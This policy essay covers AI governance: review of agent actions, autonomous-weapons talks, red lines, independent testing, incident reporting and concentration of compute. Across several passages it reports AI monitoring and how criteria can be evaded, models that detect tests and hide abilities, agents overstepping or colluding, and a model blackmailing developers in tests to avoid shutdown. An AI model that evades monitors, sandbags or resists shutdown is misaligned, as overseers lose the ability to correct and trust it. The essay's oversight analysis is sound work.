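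Selecting actions by risk can help reviewers catch far more harmful ones. Most of an agent's actions are low-risk, such as opening a file, but a few move money, delete records, contact outsiders or change the agent's own permissions. Suppose the organisation picks the 500 riskiest actions each day, and these include six of the ten harmful ones. The same reviewers would see six harmful actions a day, compared with one every ten days under random sampling. If they missed 30%, they would still catch about four a day. The organisation could also hold these 500 actions until somebody approved them, without delaying the other 99%.

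However, the four harmful actions outside the selection would go through every day, because the criteria do not cover the ways in which they are harmful. An attacker who learned the criteria could also deliberately avoid them. The organisation could add a random check of 100 of the remaining actions, but this would catch one of the four only about once every four months. It would do better to revise its criteria after each complaint or incident.

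In practice, software will have to do much of the selecting. Anthropic has tested a system in which a second AI model screens Claude Code's actions in place of the user. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the cases in which the agent had overstepped. At 50,000 actions a day, 0.4% would mean about 200 false alarms, which one reviewer could just about handle. These results are better than the six out of ten in my example would suggest, but the test had only 52 cases of overstepping. A person who sees only the flagged actions is also relying on the screening model to catch the agent's mistakes.

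### When the reviewer takes the blame

Critics expect oversight rules to produce a formality, in which an organisation assigns a person to oversee the machine, gives them too little time to do it, and blames them when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

In the standard example, one of Uber's self-driving test vehicles killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers alert. The company had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and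 received three years' probation.

Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes a military example on a much larger scale. Early in the Gaza war, it reports, Israeli operators often spent about twenty seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender, and frequently served as a "rubber stamp". The reported error rate was 10%. The Israeli military has disputed such accounts and describes Lavender as a database that analysts consult. If the figures are right, one person could pass 1,440 names in an eight-hour day, about 144 of them wrong, and every one would have a human approval on record.

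In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies require. He argued that the policies can make a flawed system look legitimate. I find little in the experiments on automation bias to contradict him.

 

The objection is strongest against requiring approval of every action, because officials with that much to review will almost certainly approve requests without checking them. It is weaker against limits, because a spending cap built into software works however tired the official is. Governments could do two things to make approval and supervision more than a formality.

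One option is to measure whether reviewers catch errors. Airports already do this by projecting images of fake weapons onto baggage screeners' X-ray screens and recording how many the screeners spot. An organisation could plant fake harmful actions among the real ones in the same way. If its reviewers caught only 12 out of 20, it would have to give them more time, better information or fewer cases. Reviewers would also see harmful actions more often, which should make the real ones easier to notice.

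The other is to keep liability with the organisation that sets the workload. A reviewer's approval should not count as a defence for a company that gave the reviewer twenty seconds to decide. Reviewers who ignored an obvious warning could still face consequences, but their employer would have a reason to make proper review possible.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have already tried to make human control an international rule for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. In November 2013, they agreed to discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Mishra reports in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* that Guterres wanted a legally binding agreement by 2026, including a ban on weapons that operate without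 human control.

He did not get one. On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

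Much of the argument was about the phrase "meaningful human control", which supporters of a treaty have used for years. The United States rejects the words "human control" and in March 2026 proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute article. American officials argue that the right amount of human involvement varies too much between weapons for a single standard, and that the existing laws of war already require human judgement where it matters.

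Later drafts referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the last week of expert talks, the chair changed this to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the new order because the old one could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked governments to attach the word "human" to both nouns. Otherwise, a state could argue that automatic controls were enough if a person had exercised judgement earlier.

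In terms of the levels described above, Israel and Singapore opposed a duty of constant supervision and defended control through limits. Turkey did too, saying that the text allowed a weapon to act on its own within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", according to the United Nations transcript. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, partly agreed, saying that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself.

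The measures in the draft were mostly limits too. Human Rights Watch listed restrictions on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Only a human could change the target or mission, and it had to be possible to deactivate the weapon. All of these have civilian equivalents. An AI agent could have a list of systems it may enter, a time limit and a maximum number of transactions, and only a human could widen its permissions.

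The draft contained no figures. The ICRC pointed out that it set no maximum area or duration, and said the measures were therefore already a bare minimum. Canada replied that states did not have to apply all of them. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would turn safeguards into options. The experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September, but Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

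Civilian talks might go better, because a limit on an agent's payments does not weaken a country's defences and companies already set such limits for their own protection. But the precedent suggests that negotiators should argue about numbers and tests early, because they can spend years on a phrase that each side reads differently. Meanwhile, the technology is advancing. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, cited reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the previous month and that Ukraine had tested similar weapons in the field.

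### Red lines

Some uses or behaviours of AI may be too dangerous to allow even with a human overseer, so some people have called for red lines. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, now co-chair of the Panel, announced it at the General Assembly. The organisers suggested red lines, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without human permission, but left the choice to governments. Governments have not reached an agreement.

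Türk took up the idea in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. He called for "agreed red lines" among the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains, and for independent verification, according to UNOG Newsroom's *HRC 63* (2026). As an example of where a line might lie, he said that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off.

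A week later he sent an open letter to governments and AI developers. It called self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He asked governments to verify what AI systems can do, and to make companies report serious incidents and examine their effects on human rights. These requests would be easier to write into law than the examples in his speech.

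His blackmail example describes a kind of behaviour that has appeared in published tests by more than one company, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. But the results depend heavily on the test. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the Claude Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. A government that wanted to ban models capable of blackmail would have to decide which of these figures to use.

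Escape from a test environment is easier to observe, but it depends on how secure the environment is and what the model has been asked to do. A testable rule would specify the environment, the task, the number of runs and the highest acceptable rate. The number of runs matters because rare attempts are easy to miss. If a model tries to escape in 1.5% of runs, a tester has only a 26% chance of seeing an attempt in 20 runs and a 78% chance in 100. Even 300 runs without an attempt would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%.

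Bans on particular uses of AI are usually easier to test. Since February 2025 the EU has banned companies from building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. An inspector can look at the database and ask where the images came from. The same law bans AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but a violation of that ban is much harder to prove. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be clear enough, but no government is likely to let foreign inspectors examine its launch systems.

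A first set of red lines would probably work best if it covered conduct that outsiders can observe, such as releasing a model that has failed a specified test. Broader prohibitions could still have political value, but they are unlikely to stop a government or company determined to cheat.

### The emergency cut-off

A small state that buys AI from abroad has less influence over the developers. Mottley's "kill switch", as allAfrica called it, would at least let the state's government stop using a model in an emergency.

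For a closed model, much of this is already possible. The health ministry's software uses digital keys to send requests to the developer's servers, and the ministry can cancel those keys. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the ministry can also withdraw the agent's access to the ministry's bank account and records. A contract clause would still help, because it could require the company to stop the agent within a fixed time, hand over its logs, and charge no penalty. It could also require other suppliers to disclose when their products depend on the same model. Otherwise, the ministry might cut off one agent and leave the model running inside its accounting software.

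The cut-off would stop the agent from making more payments, but it would not recover the money already sent. It would not affect a Barbadian bank that had its own contract with the company, unless a law gave the government power over private contracts. It could not disable copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers or stop an agent that Barbados had never bought, as in the case of the hacked bank. The government could order local internet providers to block the company's servers, but this would cut off every user in the country and would not stop an attack launched from abroad.

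The switch is also of little use if the ministry cannot manage without the agent. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and other financial firms to have exit plans for technology services that support their critical functions. A government that buys an agent could adopt the same rule, keep enough staff who know how to pay suppliers by hand, and switch the agent off for a day each year to check that suppliers still get paid.

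## Independent testing, licensing and incident reporting

Even if a government can switch off an AI agent, it must first decide whether to use it, and at present it mostly has to rely on what the developer says. Guterres has not explained how the independent evaluators in his Bridgetown proposal would work, but others have suggested parts of a procedure. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, argued that developers should release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* called for outside experts to examine a system before its developer trains it.

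### A model's path from training to use

Suppose an American company plans to train a more capable model than any before it. Together, these proposals would put the model through five steps. Nobody has published the whole procedure, so some details in the table are guesses at what a workable version would need.

| Step | Who acts | What they must see | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before training | The developer notifies its national regulator | The size of the training run, the abilities the developer expects, and the security around the model | The regulator delays the training or sets conditions |
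| Outside evaluation | Evaluators approved by the regulator | The model with and without its safeguards, and the developer's own test results | The developer fixes the problem and the evaluators test again |
| Decision on release | The regulator | The evaluators' report and the developer's case that the model is safe | The developer keeps the model back or releases it to a small group |
| Monitoring in use | The developer, with spot checks by the regulator | Logs, complaints and patterns of use | The developer restricts or withdraws the model |
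| Reports of incidents and near misses | The developer informs the regulator and any victims | What the model did, whom it affected and which controls failed | The regulator investigates, and fines a developer that hid the incident |

The regulator is national because the UN cannot bind companies. A UN framework could provide common tests and a way for countries to share incident reports.

Checking models only before release would not be enough, because a regulator doing so would have missed the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by the institute, called for "greater visibility into internal deployments" as well as mandatory incident reporting. Releasing an open-weight model, however, is almost irreversible.

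### Why testing is hard

The Panel's July report, published by the United Nations, gives several reasons to doubt the tests that these proposals depend on. Companies design most of the safety tests of their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Independent evaluators could solve that problem, but they would still face some technical problems.

A model may have already seen the answers to a published test, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. Suppose a model could solve half of a 500-question test unaided but has memorised the answers to 150 questions. It will get those 150 right and half of the other 350, scoring 65% instead of 50%. Evaluators increasingly keep their questions private for this reason.

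Tests also become too easy. The best models now answer about 95% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, correctly, up from 36% in 2023. The test has only 198 questions, so the difference between scores of 95% and 97% is about four questions and could easily be luck.

Some models can detect when they are being tested. The Panel warns that such a model could hide a dangerous ability, either on a person's instructions or of its own accord. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference between test and road emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

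Agents are even harder to assess, because their behaviour depends on their tools and surroundings. The Panel therefore wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its users, not just the model. A model that answers questions safely might behave differently with access to a health ministry's bank account. Agents working together can also fail in ways that a test of one agent would miss, for example by colluding.

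For these reasons, tests can show that a model has a capability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a computer during a test is clearly able to do so, but if it fails, the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way, given it the wrong tools or let it detect the test.

### The evidence dilemma

Better tests take time, which leads to what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but it may come too late for them to act. At the faster of METR's two rates, the tasks that agents can complete would be about 37 times as long after two years. By the end of a careful two-year study of agents in hospitals, the hospitals would have long since replaced the agents studied.

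The Panel suggests replacing fixed questions with changing, realistic environments in which a model has to complete a task. These make memorised answers less useful and let evaluators raise the difficulty, but they cost more to build than sets of fixed questions, and few organisations have invested enough in them.

Evaluators can also look inside the model, an approach called interpretability. They might read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or train a second program to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer is honest. These methods could reveal deception. But the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and the second program needs access to the model's internal activity, which developers of closed models would have to grant.

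Finally, developers and regulators can keep evaluating a model after release, using incident reports, users' experiences and anonymised data on how people use it. Developers have no common standard for analysing that usage data without invading users' privacy, and the developer of an open-weight model may have no usage data.

The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", which seems right for harms that a country can absorb and learn from. A regulator could allow release to a thousand users, see what goes wrong, and then allow more. Staged release is less reassuring if the first serious failure might be a catastrophe, and it doesn't prevent harm that a model causes before its release.

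### Bengio's proposals to the Security Council

Bengio would resolve the dilemma by putting the burden of proof on developers. They would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and then that it is safe to deploy. Governments would license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would also have to carry liability insurance and report all security incidents, using a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism.

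A strict reading of Bengio's standard of proof would prevent any company from getting a licence for a frontier agent today, because nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will follow instructions. He might accept that, since he told the Council that companies could slow down and that no one should develop a system capable of large-scale harm. A government that wanted development to continue would need a lower standard, such as passing a specified set of tests and having working safeguards, and most of the argument would then be about what results count as a pass.

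In principle, insurance gives companies a reason to improve because insurers charge careless ones more. But it only covers losses for which the insured company is liable. If the Barbadian bank cannot recover a purely financial loss in court, the insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to raise the premium. Very large losses are also hard to insure. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of cover for each reactor site, and beyond that they rely on a shared industry fund and a legal cap on liability. Compulsory insurance could probably handle hacked banks if governments first fixed the liability rules, but it would need a similar backstop to handle a catastrophe.

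Company leaders at the same meeting supported parts of this programme. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards and fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models.

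### Learning from air accidents

Aviation is probably the most useful of Bengio's three comparisons for handling incidents. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries where it was designed, built and registered can take part, as can the operator's country. Investigators try to prevent future accidents and leave questions of blame to the courts.

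When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 and killed 157 people, Ethiopia led the investigation and American investigators joined it. A similar rule for AI would let Barbados lead the inquiry into its hacked bank instead of waiting for an email, and would oblige the United States to help obtain the company's logs.

Aviation also has a good way of learning about near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removed the names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental breach of the rules can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so the tens of thousands of episodes that AI companies were reviewing in September should be manageable. An engineer at an AI company might tell a similar body for AI about a contained escape that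 the company would prefer to keep quiet.

Other parts of the aviation system would work less well for AI. People notice a plane crash at once, but the Medicare break-in went unnoticed at first. Aircraft must carry flight recorders, while AI companies largely decide how good their own logs are. Investigators who trace a crash to a faulty part can have it replaced on every aircraft of that type, but they may not be able to explain an AI model's behaviour or be sure that further training has removed it. Crash investigators also aim to finish a report within a year, by which time a frontier model may be out of date.

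### Incident reporting in the EU and at the OECD

The EU already has two sets of incident rules. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because lawmakers have postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, this duty will probably have little effect before December 2027.

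The other set covers the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August, so a five-day limit would have expired on 17 August, more than three weeks before the company wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the EU, which has no duty to pass it on to the Australian government. The rules also apply only to models on the EU market, so they may not cover an internal research agent.

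The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public database of AI incidents. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so. These definitions are a useful starting point for Bengio's common definition because they separate harm from near misses. But the database draws on news reports, so it could not have included the Medicare break-in until journalists reported it, which makes it more useful for studying trends than for warning victims.

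The UN could fill that gap without testing models itself. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that the UN should concentrate on problems that countries cannot handle alone, such as incident monitoring. Each country could name one office to receive reports from abroad and pass them to victims. Companies could report break-ins to other people's systems within days and near misses as quarterly totals, so that urgent cases don't get lost.

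### American access before release

The United States has gone further than the EU in controlling releases, though it relies much less on law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told national security agencies to set up a voluntary review. According to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, the agencies create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers submit models for review up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers can ask the government whether an unreleased model qualifies.

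President Trump's order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide for 18 days. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the government had approved a general release. The administration reportedly completed the framework for the reviews in early August but has not published it.

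Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing because companies have seen what may happen if they refuse. The Center is a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion. That agreement makes the conclusion harder to dismiss as partisan.

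The description is fair about the effect, but a normal licensing system also has published criteria, reasons for each decision and a right of appeal. Conner warns that without them, a president could give his own party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's model to help a competitor. He wants Congress to require disclosure and allow companies to challenge restrictions in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, adds that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, whether or not model weights count as speech under the US Constitution.

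Despite its faults, the American system shows that a government can hold back a frontier model at short notice. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a mandatory system would also need a government test of dangerous abilities as its foundation. But this test covers hacking, so it would not show whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in Haitian Creole.

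Other countries cannot see the test either. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American models could not undergo the comparable testing that Guterres wants unless the United States changed its rules.

### Capture, trade secrets and small developers

Independent evaluators need skills that exist mostly inside AI companies. Regulators may hire from those companies, depend on them for information and gradually adopt their point of view, which is known as regulatory capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that the AI industry's most common methods of capture included shaping public debate and expert knowledge.

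Aviation is the model for incident investigation, but it also shows the risk of letting companies assess their own safety. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the US regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the safety assessment, including work on the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws lessons from the tobacco, drug and oil industries, such as separating public from private interests and setting binding rules for contacts between officials and companies. Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator may help even more. In Gujarat, India, factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a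 factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Governments could assign AI evaluators in the same way and fund them with a levy on developers.

Companies will also object that outsiders could leak their trade secrets. This concern is reasonable, because a stolen copy of a frontier model would be very valuable. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and publishing results without technical details. Drug regulators have handled confidential data from competing companies for decades. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that learned them could train its next model to answer them. A neutral secure facility might protect both sides' secrets. A harder problem is that the more informative tests, which look inside a model, require deeper access than asking it questions and so carry more risk.

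Small developers may find the cost of evaluation harder to bear than the exposure. If an evaluation costs $1 million, it adds 0.1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to that of a $5 million run. Governments can exempt smaller models with a threshold, and few small developers build frontier models. But someone with a modest budget can take a powerful open-weight model and train away its safeguards. Governments could not realistically put every such person through a full evaluation. It would make more sense for evaluators to try removing the safeguards themselves before the original developer releases the weights.

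### Doubts about the Panel's independence

The Panel would not test models, but governments will probably rely on it to judge which tests work, so its independence matters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* recounts that governments already disagreed about this when they negotiated the Panel's mandate. Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to its administration and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

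Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the Panel has not shown how it protects its independence from states or companies. The Panel's report names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which has its roots in technology wealth, but it gives no amounts or conditions, and the Panel did not publish its members' interests with it. Tucker and colleagues also point out that the Panel criticises developers for testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. They stress that none of this proves the Panel has been captured.

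The UN has addressed some of these concerns. According to the UN's *FAQ*, Panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The disclosures do little to reassure outsiders, who cannot read them. The UN secretariat supports the Panel's work but does not direct it, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The absence of UN approval gives the Panel more freedom than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries for policymakers governments must approve line by line.

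The dispute intensified in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, and they are hard to avoid in this field. For example, Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues, has received money from the Omidyar Network, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

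Bengio co-chairs a Panel that is not allowed to prescribe policy, but as an individual he asks the Security Council to support licensing. The Panel's rules allow this, but a government that opposes licensing could easily present the Panel's warnings about testing as part of his campaign, even though the Panel's report does not call for licences.

Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to explain how it chooses topics and to publish its members' disagreements instead of a consensus that hides them. They also propose pooled funding, a committee that can exclude members from work in which they have an interest, and public declarations of interest like those in the European Medicines Agency's searchable database. The declarations would be the easiest to start with, since the UN already requires members to make them.

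## Concentration of compute and data

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, decide the price, design and future supply of advanced AI models. A government may have no say in these decisions, even if it has good evidence that a model is safe. The best-known figures for this concentration come from separate datasets and are all less exact than they appear.

### Measuring the concentration

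In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries shared 10%, according to the Panel's United Nations report. These figures are based on estimates by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched company announcements and existing lists for large clusters of AI chips, then calculated each cluster's performance from the number and type of its chips.

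The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's computing capacity. It includes about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's, and it ends in March 2025. One cluster, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, supplies about a sixth of the recorded total. Without it, the American share would fall from 75% to about 70%. The exact percentages therefore look uncertain, though the ranking of countries looks secure.

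The data is also old for this field. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, puts the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. The clusters behind the 75% figure total roughly 1.1 million H100 equivalents, or about 7% of that capacity.

A computing cluster's location does not determine who owns or uses it. A researcher in Nairobi, for example, can rent time on a cluster in Virginia. But most countries host no comparable cluster. Only 32 have data centres that can support advanced AI development, according to an Oxford analysis cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

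Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. The American and Chinese shares give 75² + 15² = 5,850. The remaining 10% adds at most 100, if one country holds all of it, so the total is between 5,850 and 5,950. The scale runs from almost zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Two equal firms would score 5,000, and American competition authorities treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

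The index is only illustrative for countries, because the United States is not a firm that sets one price for its computing power. Suppose five rival companies each owned a fifth of the American share. They would add 5 × 15² = 1,125 to the index instead of 5,625, and the total would be about 1,400 even with China counted as a single firm. But all five would have to obey the same government. The country index is therefore a poor guide to prices and a better one to the risk that one government cuts off supply. (It also suggests that an agreement on compute would be easier to enforce, since so few governments would have to act.)

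The figure for models comes from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which its staff choose by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for being widely cited. According to Stanford HAI, companies alone produced 87 of the 95 models on the list for 2025, or just over 91%. Including five joint projects between companies and universities would raise the share to 97%. The list is selective and favours expensive models over small ones with local uses, such as helping nurses in a rural clinic. The totals also change as Epoch AI adds models. The first edition of the chapter listed 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, and a later web version listed 59 and 35.

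*Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background paper for an OECD meeting, lists three steps in the chip supply chain at which one company reportedly has more than 80% of the world market. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of the graphics processors (GPUs) that developers use for AI. Jackson and Hogg took these shares from earlier studies and did not test which products compete with each other. This matters for Nvidia because a share of GPUs leaves out the custom chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. When Stanford HAI counted all AI chips by computing power, Nvidia's share was just over 60%.

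### Why a few companies lead

Training a model costs the same whether a million people use it or a billion. A $1 billion training run costs $1,000 per user in the first case and $1 in the second. The company with the most users can therefore charge less, or spend more on its next model.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware of the leading AI cluster cost about $200 million in 2019 and $7 billion in March 2025, and would cost $200 billion by 2030 if the trend continued. American government laboratories had the largest machines in 2019, but they fell behind as companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from less than 40% to about 80% in six years. Most of these companies were American because the cloud industry was already mostly American. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68% of the world cloud market in 2019.

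A developer with less money can get close to the leaders on some tasks by choosing its training data carefully, though it probably cannot overtake them across all tasks. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has almost 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but matches it on several tests, mainly because of careful data selection.

A developer with money still needs chips, and new suppliers are slow to appear. Jackson and Hogg report that a single chipmaking tool can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that a factory takes years to build. A new chip designer also has to persuade programmers to leave Nvidia's software, which many of them have used for years. Demand often exceeds supply, and the largest buyers have responded by designing their own chips. A university or a small country cannot afford to do that, and TSMC still makes almost all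 of the leading designs.

Users add to this advantage when they correct the model's mistakes and choose between its answers. The developer uses records of these corrections and choices to improve the product, which attracts more users. An American court recognized this effect in web search when it ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In 2025 it ordered the company to share some of its search and user data with competitors. The effect looks weaker for AI models so far. DeepSeek had few users outside China before January 2025, when it released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones.

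### Data and the world's languages

Nobody has a figure for data comparable to the 75% for compute, because the leading companies disclose little about their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of the training datasets for several of their largest models.

Much of the training data is open to anyone. A new developer can buy access to publishers' archives and copy large parts of the public web, although many sites now block the programs that do this. It cannot get a rival's records of what users typed and which answers they preferred. Hospitals, banks and governments hold other valuable records, most of which they cannot lawfully hand over.

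Good text written by people may also be running out. Epoch AI has projected that developers will use up the supply between 2026 and 2032, depending on the assumptions. They can generate more text with AI, and mixing it with human-written text sometimes speeds up training five- to tenfold. But Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that generated text can replace human-written text in the main training of large general models. If it cannot, private archives and user records will become more valuable, which will benefit companies that already have them.

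The shortage is much worse for languages other than English. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and AI developers serve only a small fraction of them well. A model learns a language from examples, and many languages have little writing online. Their speakers often have little money to spend on AI, so companies gain little by collecting more text. Many models also split text in these languages into more pieces than the same text in English. Developers usually charge by the piece, so these users pay more for the same text, even though the answers they get are worse.

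Errors in machine translation can be dangerous. The Panel cites translations from Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that changed smallpox to syphilis and "intravenous antibiotics" to "intravenous insecticides".

A lack of data only partly explains why AI developers leave out so many languages. The Panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations developers would need, but developers still do not serve them. A lack of money and interest seems to be the main obstacle for those languages. For most of the other 6,000, someone would first have to record people speaking them.

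### High prices

The Panel warns that dominant companies can charge "significant rents", meaning prices well above those in a competitive market. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) adds that the expected economic gains from AI depend on broad access to powerful, affordable tools.

The evidence for high prices is mixed. It is strongest for chips. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, but a shortage or a reward for years of research would also push margins up. Prices for AI models have fallen. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had dropped more than 280-fold in about two years. Some developers may be charging below cost to win customers, in which case prices could rise later.

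### Dependence on a supplier

Mottley wants small states to be able to switch off a foreign model. They also risk having someone else switch it off. This is the best-documented of the harms. The American export controls of June 2026 cut off customers worldwide from Anthropic's two most advanced models.

Such decisions are not unique to AI or to the United States. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union, but not India, imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court.

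A health ministry that used one of Anthropic's models in June could have switched to one of OpenAI's if its software worked with both. Competition between American companies helps in this way when the US government restricts only one of them, but it would not help if the government restricted them all.

### Political power without accountability

Company executives, whom voters cannot remove, decide which data to train on, which safeguards to add and when to release a model. How far the companies turn this control into political power is harder to establish.

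AI companies, their executives and their investors spend some of their money on politics. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, an American political fund with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. The companies evidently do not all want the same laws, which limits their joint influence. But a country without an AI industry has no such donors, and its citizens cannot vote in American elections.

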